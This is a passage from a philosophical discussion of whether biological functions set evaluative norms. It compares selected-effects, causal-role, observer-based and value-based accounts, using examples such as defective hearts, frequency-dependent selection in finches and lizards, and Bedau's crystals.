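Burelli takes the second step to show that functions are not merely descriptive properties, since people ascribe them to things that do not perform them. This does not follow, because a thing can keep a historical property however it behaves now. A letter from Lisbon is still from Lisbon after it arrives somewhere else, and nobody thinks this makes its origin more than a descriptive fact. Garson's comparison of functions with siblings and igneous rocks relies on the same point.

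Burelli also counts Millikan among those who developed Wright's analysis to include normative evaluations. But Millikan denies that an item is bad because it fails to perform its function, so her theory supports his argument only through the third step. The fourth step introduces "good" and "bad", and he supports it mainly with examples.

He begins with a knife. Knives are for cutting, so a good knife is one that cuts well. A knife that is light, durable, well balanced and pleasant to look at but will not cut is not a good knife. The standard is not moral, and the ability to cut would be a drawback in a microwave or a human being. This is persuasive, but knives have makers and users who want them to cut, and those wants may be what makes a sharp knife good.

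His next example, the heart, is the only one of the four whose function comes from natural selection. A good heart pumps blood well. Burelli says Hitler's heart was good if it pumped *his* blood well, whatever reasons other people had for wanting it to be a bad one. But a sound heart also benefited Hitler, and von Wright would call it good for that reason. Deciding between the two explanations requires an item that performs its function without benefiting its owner. Burelli knows this can happen, as when a polar bear's fur overheats it at the equator, but he does not return to such cases when he says what makes a heart good.

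Burelli uses the example of an assassin to discuss conflicts between functional standards and morality. If an assassin's function is to kill on demand, a good assassin is good at killing. If morality also forbids killing for money, no good person can be a good assassin. The two standards differ even if morality is more permissive. A killer who targeted only people who deserved to die, and always bungled the job, might be a good man, but it would be odd to call him a good assassin. Burelli thinks that the moral standard easily outweighs the functional one here, and that there should be no assassins.

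Burelli thinks soldiers are harder to do without. If a soldier's function is organised violence, the German army in the Second World War had many good soldiers, however repugnant its cause. A man who scrupulously respected the laws of war but could not fight would not be a good soldier. If morality forbids all harm to other people, a good person could not be a good soldier, but many would say that political institutions cannot survive without soldiers. He concludes that a functional standard can take precedence over a moral one.

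He anticipates the objection that people accept the standard for soldiers and reject the one for assassins because they morally approve of soldiering and not of assassination. He replies that a soldier in an unjust war may still be a good soldier, and that a good assassin might be useful for a morally acceptable end. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the standard for soldiers is itself moral. But a critic can accept the standard and say that only the value of survival gives it any weight against morality.

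We learn little about selection from either occupation. People know what a good assassin is because they know what "assassin" means, without asking how the occupation came to exist or why it has lasted. Geach had already used the example of a good burglar to show that a thing can be good of its kind without being morally good. Burelli needed to show that ancestry can set the standard where nobody's purposes do, and the heart is his only example that could support this.

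### One standard or countless ones

There are a great many functions, and if each sets its own standard, there may seem to be as many kinds of normativity as there are functions, which would make the idea seem trivial. Burelli takes this worry from Maynard and Worsnip, who wrote of an "almost unlimited proliferation of kinds". He answers that there is only one kind, functional normativity, with many instances. Similarly, prudence requires different things of different people, because different things are good for them, but nobody concludes that each person has a separate kind of prudence.

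The answer does reduce many functional standards to a single formula, "do what explains why your type exists", which yields pumping for hearts and heating food for microwaves. But a single formula can also be purely descriptive. "Do what most members of your type do" also has countless instances, with one result for camouflaged mice and another for hearts. The instances of prudence share more than a formula, because each concerns what is good for someone. Burelli cannot appeal to that, because he wants functional standards to hold whether or not they serve the organism's welfare.

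### What Neander meant by an "evaluative standard"

Burelli argues from malfunction to a standard by relying on a sentence that Neander published in 1999. Neander wrote that anyone who ascribes a natural function to a thing ascribes an "evaluative standard" to it, which the thing may fail to meet "even chronically". By "chronically" she meant systematically and consistently, and even under ideal circumstances.

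Calling a standard "evaluative" could mean that missing it is bad, or only that one can assess things by it, as an inspector assesses whether a bolt is ten millimetres wide. The weaker meaning fits Neander's sentence better. She has just said that a function is a kind of normative property, and she offers the phrase about an evaluative standard to explain this. She then mentions the possibility of failure, but not value.

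The word "chronically" rules out a current average as the standard, because the hearts in a population cannot all pump less than the average for that population. But the standard could still be just what ancestral hearts did, because every living heart could fall short of that. The weaker reading fits Neander's later description of functional norms as descriptive, though she may have changed her mind. Either way, the sentence supports Burelli's third step but not his fourth.

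### Post's comparison with temperature

John F. Post, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, hoped to show that norms are part of nature without analysing what anybody means by "good" or "supposed to". In the draft *From Is to Ought*, he takes the physics of temperature as his model. Physicists did not arrive at the kinetic theory by studying the word "hot". They proposed that the temperature of a liquid is, or is at least equivalent to, the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and they kept the proposal because it explained so much. Post makes a proposal of the same sort about biological adaptations:

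*A* is for *E* if and only if *E* is the effect for which selection favoured earlier instances of *A*.

The black colour of peppered moths is for camouflage, for example, because selection favoured it for camouflaging earlier moths. (Post adds further clauses for purposes that are new to an individual, such as a chick's imprinting on the particular hen that is its mother.)

Post uses the comparison to answer two well-known objections. Following Hume, a critic may say that nobody can deduce what a heart ought to do from a description of its history. Post agrees, but adds that nobody can deduce that coffee is hot merely from a description of its molecules. Both deductions work once a principle connecting the description to the conclusion is added. The other objection comes from G. E. Moore, who argued that being good cannot be the same as having some natural property, because one can know that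 a thing has the property and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Post replies that one can also know how much energy the molecules have and sensibly ask whether the coffee is hot. This shows that people have two notions, but it does not show that the notions refer to two different things.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons object that a normative property has "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, and that equating it with an ordinary natural property removes the normativity. Post accepts that to-be-pursuedness is essential, but he thinks pumping blood is to be pursued in the sense that the heart is supposed to pursue it. He equates this too with the fact that selection favoured hearts for pumping, and equating two things does not eliminate either of them.

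Post is right about equations in general. But people could feel heat and read thermometers long before they knew about molecules, and the kinetic theory explained what they had observed. Post needs something similar for the normative side of functions. He argues that functions help to explain and predict. On his view, the moth's colour exists because it is for camouflage, and someone who knows what hearts are for can predict how a heart will behave if it works as it was selected to work. But a follower of Millikan can give the same explanation and make the same prediction by citing past effects, without saying that any heart is good.

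Post also concedes that a new theory has to preserve enough of the old notion to deserve the old name. In Einstein's theory, for example, mass is not conserved in all interactions, but it still determines how strongly a body resists changes in its motion. Philosophers disagree about what a theory of "good" would have to preserve. J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are objective values, allowed that a good knife is one able to do what knives are for, but held that "good" in this use always brings in something like interests or wants. Post refuses to let such ordinary notions decide the issue. That may be fair when the terms in question are "for" and "supposed to", which his principles cover. Extending the principles to "good" would require saying which features of goodness remain without wants and interests. Post calls what he has found "primitive or minimal normativity", and thinks that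 in itself it has little to do with morality.

### Whether "good" is shorthand

Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, sets out to defend real norms in nature, but he finds the usual appeal to selection unconvincing. Some organisms act in ways that continue their lines and others do not, but it is unclear that any standard required them to do so, and calling the survivors successes therefore looks like a metaphor. He also thinks that picking out the effects that matter to an explanation is not enough. The Moon's gravity, unlike its magnetic field, helps to explain the tides, yet nobody thinks its gravity is literally *for* making tides.

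The same suspicion applies to calling a heart "good at pumping". Perhaps the phrase only means that this heart does what selection favoured earlier hearts for doing. If so, Millikan can use it, because it adds nothing to her descriptive standard.

Geach provides part of an answer. Even if "good knife" is equivalent to some longer description of a knife, "good" does not mean what the rest of that description means. The square of 2 is the double of 2, but "square of" does not mean "double of", since the square of 3 is 9 and its double is 6. Similarly, "good" may contribute the same meaning to "good knife", "good heart" and "good thief", although it picks out different qualities in each. But squaring has a rule we can state, which is to multiply the number by itself. If the rule for "good" is only that the thing meets the standard its function sets, the word has a constant meaning but still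 adds nothing to what Millikan accepts.

It might add something when two items both perform a function and one of them is better. The single-celled organisms described earlier have pumps that expel the water that seeps into them. Suppose 10 units seep in every hour, and selection favoured pumps that expel 10. A mutant pump expels 14, so its cell loses 4 units an hour and shrinks. If the cells then move to water in which 14 units seep in every hour, a cell with an ordinary pump gains 4 units an hour and swells, while the mutant's cell stays the same size.

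Which pump is better depends on how one describes what selection favoured. If it favoured expelling water, the mutant is better in both places. If it favoured expelling 10 units an hour, the ordinary pump is better in both. If it favoured keeping the amount of water steady, the ordinary pump is better in the old water and the mutant in the new. The history fits each description, because the earlier pumps did all three.

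Most people would probably choose the description about keeping the water steady, but they could do so for either of two reasons. One is that carriers left more offspring because their water level was steady, and expelling still more would not have helped. That is a fact about causes, and "better" is still shorthand for it. The other is that the cell needs a steady level. Then "better" means something more, but only because the cell's good helps set the standard. Von Wright would welcome this, and so, in a different way, would Philippa Foot, who judges living things by their species' form of life. But accepting it means giving up the claim that selection history sets the standard by itself.

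A defender could make a weaker claim and say, with Thomson, that any judgement that a thing is good in some respect is evaluative. The view is easy to accept in that sense, but only because a thing can so easily be good in some respect. Thomson remarks that a thing good in no other way would at least be good for use in a discussion of whether everything is good in some respect. A defender who wants to disagree with Millikan about more than the word "evaluative" would have to find an item whose function benefits nothing and serves nobody's wants, and then show that performing that function makes the item better, and not just more like its ancestors.

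## The view that function norms come from observers, not from selection history

Millikan and Burelli disagree about whether a heart that cannot pump is a bad heart, but they agree that its selection history sets a standard it fails to meet. Other philosophers think selection history sets no standard, not even a descriptive one. On their view, past hearts pumped and this one does not, but the idea that it was supposed to pump comes from observers. These philosophers disagree about whether observers contribute a value, an interest in explaining something, or only an expectation.

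Paul Sheldon Davies made the most detailed case against selected-effects norms in his book *Norms of Nature* (2001). He defends a version of Cummins's causal-role account and thinks a naturalistic philosophy of biology should give up the notion of malfunction.

### Davies on why a failed heart has no function

Davies's argument depends on how selection sorts traits. Before 1850, about 99% of the peppered moths near Manchester had pale wings, which hid them on lichen-covered trees. Soot then killed the lichen and darkened the trunks, and by the end of the century about 99% had dark wings. Davies distinguishes the generic type, which here is wing colouring of any shade, from the selected functional type, which contains only the variant that did well. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction Defended*, reconstructs his argument in detail. Applied to hearts, it goes roughly like this:

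1. Selection requires variation. Some ancestral hearts pumped well enough to give their owners an advantage, and others did not.
2. Selected-effects theory assigns the function of pumping to the successful hearts and to later hearts of the same type.
3. The property that defines this type is the one selection favoured, namely the capacity to pump.
4. A heart that cannot pump lacks this property.
5. It therefore belongs to the generic type but not to the functional type, so it does not have the function of pumping.
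6. An item malfunctions only if it has a function that it cannot perform.
7. A heart that cannot pump therefore does not malfunction.

A selected-effects theorist might reject the third step and assign the function to the generic type. Davies thinks the theory would then use "T" in two senses. According to the theory, there are Ts today because past Ts did something that helped their bearers reproduce. The Ts that helped were the successful variants, so he thinks "T" must also mean the successful variants when it refers to present items. Assigning the function to the generic type would also give the wrong results. That type includes pale wings as well as dark ones, so a pale moth on a sooty trunk would have malfunctioning wings, when it just has the less successful variant.

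Davies also doubts that a history of reproduction could create any norm. He asks which causal properties of the history could do this and finds none. He argues, again in a review of the collection *Functions* (Davies 2014), that norms of performance are plausible only if there are abstract "offices" or "roles" for traits to occupy, and that naturalists should not believe in these because they cause nothing. Glenn Parsons, in a review of *Norms of Nature*, thinks this objection fails. If having a function simply is having a certain history, it makes no sense to ask how the history produces the function. This reply is enough for Millikan, whose norm is only a comparison with ancestors, but anyone who also thinks that a failed heart is bad would still have to explain where the badness comes from.

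### Replies about what makes something a heart

Parsons also questions the move from the third step to the fifth. One can identify a type by a property without requiring every member to have it. People may know a family by its red hair, yet a dark-haired daughter still belongs to it. For selection to have favoured hearts for pumping, many hearts must have pumped, but not every heart had to.

Sullivan-Bissett takes the argument more seriously, though she thinks it covers fewer cases than Davies believes. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed had the defining property to begin with. Davies holds that it leaves the functional type when it loses the capacity, but she finds no argument for this in his work. That leaves hearts that could never pump. Selected-effects theorists want to count malformed organs as malfunctioning too, so she revises the theory to include them. On her account,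 a trait has the function of doing F if and only if:

- it has at least one of a certain set of structural properties;
- it stands in a causal-historical relation to an earlier trait that had one of the same set of structural properties, had a further property that enabled it to do F, and owed its selection to doing F.

The set is wide enough to include structures that don't enable a trait to do F. Sullivan-Bissett suggests specifying the set by gene expression, the process by which cells use the information in genes to make proteins and other products. A heart qualifies if the gene expression that built it was close enough to the gene expression that built successful ancestral hearts. This excludes what Millikan calls a glob of misplaced organic matter. The historical condition alone would not be enough, since a person's lungs also have a historical connection to ancestral hearts but are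 not for pumping blood.

This answers the charge of equivocation, because the revised theory openly uses two types. One type contains only hearts that pumped successfully. The organisms with those hearts left descendants, whose hearts belong to a wider type that includes some malformed ones. It is unsurprising that some are malformed, since successful parents can have unsuccessful offspring.

Neander and Rosenberg's way of sorting traits by descent leads to a similar result. They were answering Bence Nanay's argument that selected-effects theory is circular. Finding a trait's function requires knowing which earlier items were of the same type, but if function defines the type, one has to know the function first. Sorting by descent avoids the circle, since biologists can trace a penguin's flipper back to the wings of flying birds without deciding what either is for. If this is right, Davies's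 third step is false, because a stretch of lineage defines the type and a heart can belong to it without being able to pump.

### A heart with a hole in its septum

Sullivan-Bissett tests her account on Holt-Oram syndrome, which affects about one in 100,000 people. It results from mutations in the gene TBX5. Most of these mutations prevent cells from making a protein that activates other genes needed for the normal development of the heart and arms. A common result is a hole in the heart's septum.

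Suppose that a child is born with a hole in the septum, which normally separates oxygen-rich blood from the lungs and oxygen-poor blood from the rest of the body, and that the hole is so large that the two mix freely. A heart with such a hole usually still pumps, though less effectively. If the property that selection favoured was pumping blood at all, this heart has it and belongs to Davies's functional type. The failure is easier to see in the septum, which does not keep the two kinds of blood apart.

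Davies's argument implies that this septum does not malfunction, because it never had the capacity to separate blood and so is not of the type that selection favoured for doing so. On Sullivan-Bissett's account it does malfunction, because only one gene has gone wrong and the result is much closer to a working heart than to a glob. Neander and Rosenberg's method also implies that it malfunctions, because the child's septum descends from septa that selection favoured for separating blood, and this selection has not stopped. The mutation doesn't start a new stretch of the lineage, because selection has not begun to favour septa with holes.

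More extreme malformations are harder cases. Sullivan-Bissett says that gene expression must fall within the range of a "reasonable attempt" to produce a heart, which she admits is a metaphor. She thinks the physical features that selection targeted determine the range in each case. But selection acted on hearts that existed, and it is unclear how that could determine how far a new malformation may depart from them. Neander and Rosenberg don't need a range of structures, but if inherited genes produced a useless lump of muscle where the heart should be, they would have to say either that the lump is a very badly malfunctioning heart or that descent is not enough to make something a heart.

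A vague boundary does not make every case a matter of choice, even if, as Davies could argue, the observer decides the borderline cases. A septum with a hole in it is not near the boundary. I think the replies succeed against the claim that selected-effects malfunction is impossible.

Millikan has come to doubt that malfunctions are common. According to Sullivan-Bissett, she now attributes most failures to conditions that differ from those in which ancestral items performed their functions. If radiation disturbs gene expression and produces a heart that needs artificial help to pump, Sullivan-Bissett would say that the heart is malfunctioning, provided that its gene expression stays within the range. Millikan would say that it was produced under abnormal conditions. Her descriptive standard still applies despite this change of mind, because the heart fails to do what its ancestors did.

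In his 2001 review of *Norms of Nature*, Ed Brandon points out that a heart that cannot pump also belongs to a narrower type, hearts that selection did not favour. He asks what we should do because it belongs to that type, and concludes that any norm we associate with its membership comes from our own interests. Millikan can reply that the heart exists partly because other hearts pumped, and not because some failed to. That is a reason to compare it with the hearts that pumped, whatever the observer's interests. But it is not a reason to do anything about the heart, so anyone who wants the norm to guide action still has to answer Brandon's question.

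### Expectation without value

Davies still has to explain why people find it so natural to say that a failed heart was supposed to pump. He models his explanation on David Hume's account of causation. Hume thought that when people repeatedly see one kind of event followed by another, they form a habit of expecting the second after the first, then mistake this habit for a necessary connection between the events. On Davies's account, people expect the next heart to pump because they have examined many hearts that do and have begun to understand how circulation works. When one doesn't, they describe their disappointed expectation as a defect in the heart.

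This account doesn't require anyone to care about the outcome. An astronomer who expected a comet on Tuesday may say it was supposed to appear then, without thinking the comet is worse for being late. If people mean only this when they say what a heart is supposed to do, they are expressing a prediction based on experience.

But a cardiologist who has seen a scan may expect a particular heart to fail and still say that it is supposed to pump. Davies can answer that the relevant expectation is about hearts in general. Sperm are a harder case, because biologists expect nearly all of them to fail to fertilise an egg, yet think that sperm are for fertilising eggs. Here he could appeal to biologists' understanding of the system, since they expect that when reproduction takes place, a sperm will have fertilised an egg.

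That answer seems to count too many things as malfunctions. Many tumours release substances that make blood vessels grow towards them, and an oncologist understands how this helps the tumours grow. If one tumour attracts no vessels and starves, she may be as surprised as a physiologist whose experimental heart stops beating. Yet few people would say that something had gone wrong with the tumour. Davies could say that people ought to treat the two cases alike, but he set out to explain how they actually talk. Parsons complains that Davies hardly develops the Humean account, and that it may need much more work, given the known problems with Hume's theory of causation.

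### Values and interests

John Searle's account explains the tumour case more easily. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he says that nature contains causes but no functions. Hearts pump blood, which helps keep animals alive. Someone who calls pumping the heart's function places these causes within a system of values that people hold, and in biology people take the value of survival for granted. Searle imagines people who think that nothing matters more than glorifying God with thumping noises. For them, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one. Most people see nothing wrong with the starved tumour because they do not want tumours to grow.

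Searle also objects to definitions like Millikan's. Colds exist partly because they spread cold germs, so he thinks such a definition would make spreading germs the function of colds. A follower of Millikan could reply that some of the virus's traits have this function but that a cold has no function in the patient. On Searle's simpler explanation, calling this the function of colds sounds wrong because patients do not value the spread of germs.

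His account has more trouble with parasites. Researchers who want to wipe out malaria assign functions to the parts of the malaria parasite and look for drugs that stop those parts from working. They do not value the parasite's survival. One could say that they take its survival for granted as a value while studying the parasite, but then "value" seems to mean only an outcome they have chosen to explain.

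Valerie Gray Hardcastle comes closer to this view in *On the Normativity of Functions* (2002), where she argues that the norms depend on inquirers' interests, which differ between disciplines. A parasitologist wants to know how a parasite survives, and judges its parts by what they contribute to its survival. Similarly, an oncologist could say that a tumour's mechanism for attracting blood vessels had failed relative to the growth she was trying to explain, without having wanted or expected the tumour to grow.

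These accounts have different consequences for the woman waiting for a heart transplant. On Searle's view, calling her heart defective is an evaluation based on the value people place on survival. On Davies's view, it means only that her heart differs from what people have come to expect, not that this is bad. On Hardcastle's view, whether her heart is defective depends on what the inquirer is trying to explain. Only Searle makes the ordinary "supposed to" evaluative, and he takes the value from people, not from the history of hearts.

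Davies also disagrees with Searle about functions themselves. He holds that causal-role functions would exist even without minds, since living things could still stay alive and their parts would still help them do so. He adds that whole communities can have justified but mistaken beliefs about what something does, as when doctors trust a procedure because of trials and it turns out not to work. Agreement among observers therefore does not create a function. On his view, observers supply only the impression that a part *ought* to do its work.

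### Whether biologists need malfunction

If malfunction comes from observers, biologists might be able to do without the concept, as Cummins and Wouters suggest. Wouters attributes the revival of the debate to philosophers who wanted naturalistic theories of mind and language, not to an interest in biology. Sullivan-Bissett accepts that such philosophers have a separate project, and says her own account belongs to it. She adds that philosophers who want an account true to biological practice may find little of interest in her paper.

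A physiologist can explain the effects of a hole in the heart's septum without saying what the septum is supposed to do. Pressure is usually higher on the left side, so blood leaks to the right and passes through the lungs again. The heart then has to work harder to deliver the same amount of blood to the body. If this makes a child breathless, her parents and surgeon already have a reason to close the hole.

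Davies thinks causal-role functions are enough to explain even the history of selection. One can treat a population as a system with the capacity to evolve, then explain that capacity by how its parts contribute to it. In the earlier example of the single-celled organisms, the carriers' higher rate of reproduction explains how the population changed, and their pumps explain the higher rate. This account describes the rise from 1% to 99% without implying that any pump is supposed to expel water. Millikan could accept this account and still compare a later pump with the earlier ones.

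Neander had a different reason for thinking that biologists need a notion of normal function. As Dewey explains in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, Neander (2017) pointed out that living things can do far more than anyone could study. Only death and the laws of nature limit the ways bodies can go wrong, whereas healthy bodies are fairly alike because selection has spread many of the same traits through a species. Biologists can therefore generalise by describing healthy bodies and setting the failures aside. This is a good reason for textbooks to describe a working heart, but Davies can accept that working hearts are alike and use that similarity to explain why people expect the next heart to pump.

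### Traits that help only some of the time

Neander's argument assumes that selection has consistently favoured traits for what they do. In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* (2022), Christie, Brusse and colleagues argued that it often has not. One of those colleagues, Griffiths, had defended a version of selected-effects theory in the 1990s. The paper disputes the claim that a trait's selected effect explains why the trait exists, which Christie and colleagues regard as the main support for treating selected effects as a standard of normal and defective. They do not claim that observers create functional norms.

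One of their examples is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches have more testosterone than black-headed ones and drive them away from nesting holes. But as red-heads become more common, they compete with one another more often, which leaves them less time and energy for raising young. Wild populations have about one red-head to every three black-heads.

Biologists model such cases with the Hawk-Dove game. Two hawks fight over a resource worth *V*, and the loser pays a cost *C*, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes everything, while two doves share equally. Suppose that *V* is 2 and *C* is 8. If hawks make up a share *p* of the population, the average payoffs are:

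- for a hawk, −3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 5*p*;
- for a dove, 1 − *p*.

Each payoff is the number of offspring above or below some baseline. When 10% of the population are hawks, a hawk gets 1.5 and a dove 0.9, so hawks spread. When half are hawks, a hawk gets −0.5 and a dove 0.5, so hawks decline. The payoffs are equal when hawks make up 25%, which is also the share of red-heads in the wild.

Selected-effects theory implies that the function of the red-heads' extra testosterone is to win nesting holes. Christie and colleagues object that this function does not explain why a quarter of the birds have the extra testosterone. Nor does it explain well why red-heads exist at all, since models suggest that a population of red-heads would collapse without black-heads. The main explanation is that each kind does better when it is rare, which the statement of function leaves out.

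They make a similar point with an imaginary history of zebra stripes. If biting flies evolve to prefer whichever pattern is common, stripes deter flies only while stripes are rare. When stripes spread, the flies adapt and bite striped zebras more. This cycle may repeat, with stripes increasing bites about half the time. Yet according to the theory, the function of stripes is still simply to deter flies.

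A related problem arises with some annual plants, whose seeds sprout in different years so that one drought cannot kill them all. The benefit depends on how the plant does over good and bad years combined. In a simplified case, one strategy multiplies the number of plants by 1 in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, while a cautious strategy multiplies it by 0.71 in both. The cautious strategy has the lower average, 0.71 against 0.75, but after one year of each kind it leaves 0.504 of the original number, while the other leaves 0.5. A cautious plant's seed that stays dormant through a good spring misses a chance to grow, but it is doing what helped its ancestors survive droughts.

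Garson replies that a statement of function may explain only why a trait's frequency is above zero, not why most members of the population have it. He mentions the ruff, a wading bird with three forms of male, as a case in which selection can hold a trait at a stable frequency below 100%. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, adds that a selected effect is never the whole explanation, because even in simple cases a full explanation would have to mention the trait's genetic basis and the alternatives available to selection. In his view, functions need only follow from a population's complete history, and nobody has to be able to work out that history from the functions.

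Okasha thinks the theory works well when selection leads to a stable balance, as with the finches. Each bird does as well as it can given what the others do, and if extra testosterone stopped helping red-heads win nesting holes, selection would quickly remove it. I think this is right about the finches, because a red-head that cannot compete for a nesting hole falls short of what kept its type in the population, however many red-heads there are.

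Okasha does find a different weakness in selected-effects theory, which appears in populations where the mix of strategies never stabilizes. In some populations of the Californian side-blotched lizard, aggressive orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones. Yellow-throated males look like females and sneak matings from the orange-throated males, but the blue-throated males defeat them. Each kind becomes common in turn, and at any time most males are following a strategy that is becoming rarer. Selected-effects theory still assigns each strategy a function, based on the periods when it was spreading. Okasha thinks this is a mistake, because for much of the cycle the orange-throated males' aggression is making them rarer. Requiring a trait to be useful now would avoid this problem, but then functions would keep appearing and disappearing during each cycle.

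Dewey asks why anyone should single out the helpful effects in such cases. In the imaginary history, attracting flies matters as much as deterring them in explaining how common stripes are. Dewey reports Justine Kingsbury's answer that the theory concerns only what stripes did when they contributed to fitness. Dewey replies that this removes the original reason for choosing selected effects, which was that they explained the trait. Shea (2024) defends the choice for theories of representation, where functions pick out the outcomes that selection has systematically stabilised. He thinks they can do so even in the complex balances that Christie and colleagues describe. Dewey accepts at most that this would justify singling out a small share of selected effects, since most traits do not represent anything.

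If Christie and colleagues are right, it is hard to say what standard a zebra's stripes should meet. The full explanation of the stripes involves the preferences of flies and the changing proportions of striped and plain animals, and no single zebra can succeed or fail at getting those proportions right. The standard could be conditional, so that stripes are supposed to deter flies while striped animals are rare. A zebra whose stripes attract flies in a mostly striped herd would then have nothing wrong with it, just as a sound eye in a dark cave has nothing wrong with it. This standard could still come from selection history, but it would be much more complicated than "stripes are for deterring flies".

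Anyone who keeps the simple standard has to choose deterring flies over attracting them, although both are part of the explanation. A biologist might choose deterring because she is studying how zebras avoid disease, in which case the standard reflects her interests, much as Hardcastle says. She might also choose it because bites are bad for zebras. The standard then depends on a value, but that value is the zebra's good rather than the biologist's interests.

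## The view that functions involve value that history cannot supply

To show that selection history by itself makes things good or bad, Burelli would need an item whose selected effect benefits nothing and serves nobody's wants. Mark Bedau described such an item in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (1991) but drew the opposite conclusion. He imagined a lifeless world in which natural selection acts on crystals, and argued that this world contains no teleology, meaning that nothing in it is for an end. He thinks teleology involves some real good, which a history of selection does not supply. Several other philosophers agree, though they disagree about where the good comes from.

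### A stick, some crystals and a living thing

Bedau also gives an example that he credits to Robert Van Gulick. A stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that holds it there. The stick is there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash is a consequence of the stick's being there, so the stick satisfies both clauses of Wright's 1973 formula. Yet the stick does not create the backwash in order to stay where it is.

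This is a counterexample to the claim that an effect is a function whenever it helps explain why the thing that produces it is there. It does not refute Millikan or Neander, because the stick is not a copy of earlier sticks that created backwashes. Garson may have more trouble with it, since he does not require copying. If many sticks compete for the only place against the rock, and the ones that make the strongest backwash stay, the sticks seem to form a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting.

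Bedau uses the crystals to argue that even a history of natural selection is not sufficient for a function. The crystals might, for example, grow in layers on a stream bed, with each layer copying the flaws of the one below, and fragments might break off and start new crystals. If one flaw makes crystals grip the bed more firmly, so that they leave 1.1 fragments for every 1.0 that the others leave, the flaw spreads just as the water pump did in the earlier example. The example leaves open whether such a history is necessary for a function.

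Millikan could accept that gripping the bed is the flaw's proper function. On her view, this means only that the flaw is there because earlier flaws of its type gripped the bed, which is true. The crystals are a harder case for Burelli, who would have to say that a flaw that fails to grip is a bad one, although no crystal, animal or person is worse off. He could insist on this, but it is hard to see how calling the flaw bad would then mean anything more than that it differs from its ancestors.

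A selected-effects theorist who doesn't want crystals to have functions can add a condition. Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, considers the proposal that something has a function if and only if selection favoured the effect and the thing is part of a living thing. Whether this brings value back depends on what "living" means. Nguyen reports a working definition that the synthetic biologist Steen Rasmussen uses, on which a chemical system is alive if it combines three things:

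- a program, meaning encoded information that controls growth and reproduction;
- a metabolism, which takes in resources and uses them for growth and repair;
- a container, which holds the system together and protects it.

A chemist could check for all three without judging that anything is good, so the condition itself is value-free.

It is harder to say why being alive should matter. Bedau can answer that things can go well or badly for living things and not for crystals. Someone who rejects this answer could say that biologists only talk about functions where there is life, but that doesn't explain why they do. Requiring life also excludes too much, because a spider's web has a function and is not part of the spider. Millikan could not adopt this requirement, since her theory covers tools and words. And Nguyen points out that Bedau later defended a view of life on which crystals count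 as alive, in which case the requirement would not exclude them.

Nguyen argues that requiring the item to be part of a living thing does not rescue Wright's formula either. In Nguyen's example, the thing pinned against the rock is a branch that has sagged into the stream but is still part of a living tree. Making a backwash is not the branch's function. The example works against Wright's formula, but it does not affect an account that requires both selection and life, because selection never favoured branches for making backwashes. A counterexample to that account would need an effect that selection favoured in a living thing but that did the living thing no good.

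### What a marble in a bowl lacks

Philosophers have also tried value-free accounts that don't rely on history. Some drew on cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, and held that a system has a goal if it returns to a certain state after disturbances. For example, a mammal's blood stays about 90% water because, when the proportion rises, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less. But a marble displaced from the bottom of a bowl also returns there, and nobody thinks it has a goal.

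Bedau argued in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992) that making a system like the marble more complicated would not be enough to give it a goal. He described a series of increasingly complicated pendulums. One has a steel bob that hangs on a rubber band from a balloon and swings above an electromagnet. The temperature, and so the length of the rubber band, varies with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum depends on many independent forces, but it has no more of a goal than a simple pendulum does.

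Bedau then imagines the same marble and bowl inside an animal, as an organ of balance. The animal keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. The marble moves as it did before, but now its movement has a function, and Bedau thinks this is at least partly because the movement benefits something. He denies that being part of a larger system is enough to explain the change, because a solar system might contain a simple self-righting part and still have no goals.

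But an animal, unlike a solar system, has ancestors as well as a good of its own. If those ancestors left more offspring because of this organ, a selected-effects theorist can explain the organ's function without mentioning benefit. To separate the two explanations, Bedau would need an example of an organ that benefits its owner but has no selection history.

Nguyen tries to provide one. Suppose scientists build the first living cell from lifeless molecules and call it Eve. One part of Eve, the "metabolizer", uses resources from the surroundings to grow and repair the cell. Eve has no parents, so natural selection did not favour her metabolizer for anything, but it seems to have a function. One could reply that its function comes from the scientists' intentions, as a watch's does. Nguyen therefore adds Alice, who has built hundreds of such cells but now believes, after hitting her head, that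 the metabolizer stores information. She still remembers how to arrange the molecules, and she makes Steve, an exact duplicate of Eve. Alice did not intend Steve's metabolizer to metabolize, yet Steve would die without it, and Nguyen thinks metabolizing is its function.

Steve may have more of a history than Nguyen allows. Alice presumably kept her procedure because the cells it produced lived, and they lived because their metabolizers worked. Steve's metabolizer might therefore count as a copy of earlier ones under Millikan's theory. Nguyen could remove this history by making Steve the first cell of his kind, but Millikan would then say that the metabolizer is useful and has no proper function, as she says of the parts of a person's accidental double. Nguyen admits that he cannot persuade someone willing to say this. He asks only that philosophers who replace the ordinary notion of function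 say so openly, as Millikan did.

### From benefit to value

Nguyen also offers a direct argument that functions are evaluative:

1. Some biological facts are facts about what the parts of organisms are for.
2. A part of a living thing has the function of doing something only if doing it is, in itself, good for that living thing.
3. Functions are therefore evaluative properties.
4. So some scientific facts are evaluative.

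He tests the second step on a man tortured so terribly that staying alive is no longer good for him, though his heart still has the function of pumping. Nguyen replies that the step requires only a *pro tanto* good, one that counts for something even if other things outweigh it, and he thinks being alive is still such a good for the man.

The third step does not follow from the second. Even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, having a heart is not the same as having kidneys. Similarly, selection might favour only effects that benefit organisms. Functions and benefits would then always occur together but still be different things. Nguyen adds that benefit explains why the heart's function is to pump and not to thump, but selection history explains this equally well.

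In his paper on goal-directed systems, Bedau says that X is good for Y if Y has interests of its own that do not depend on the value anyone else places on Y, and X promotes or helps to constitute those interests. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant has no mind. The vortex in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but Bedau denies that water is good for it, because nothing can make a vortex better or worse off.

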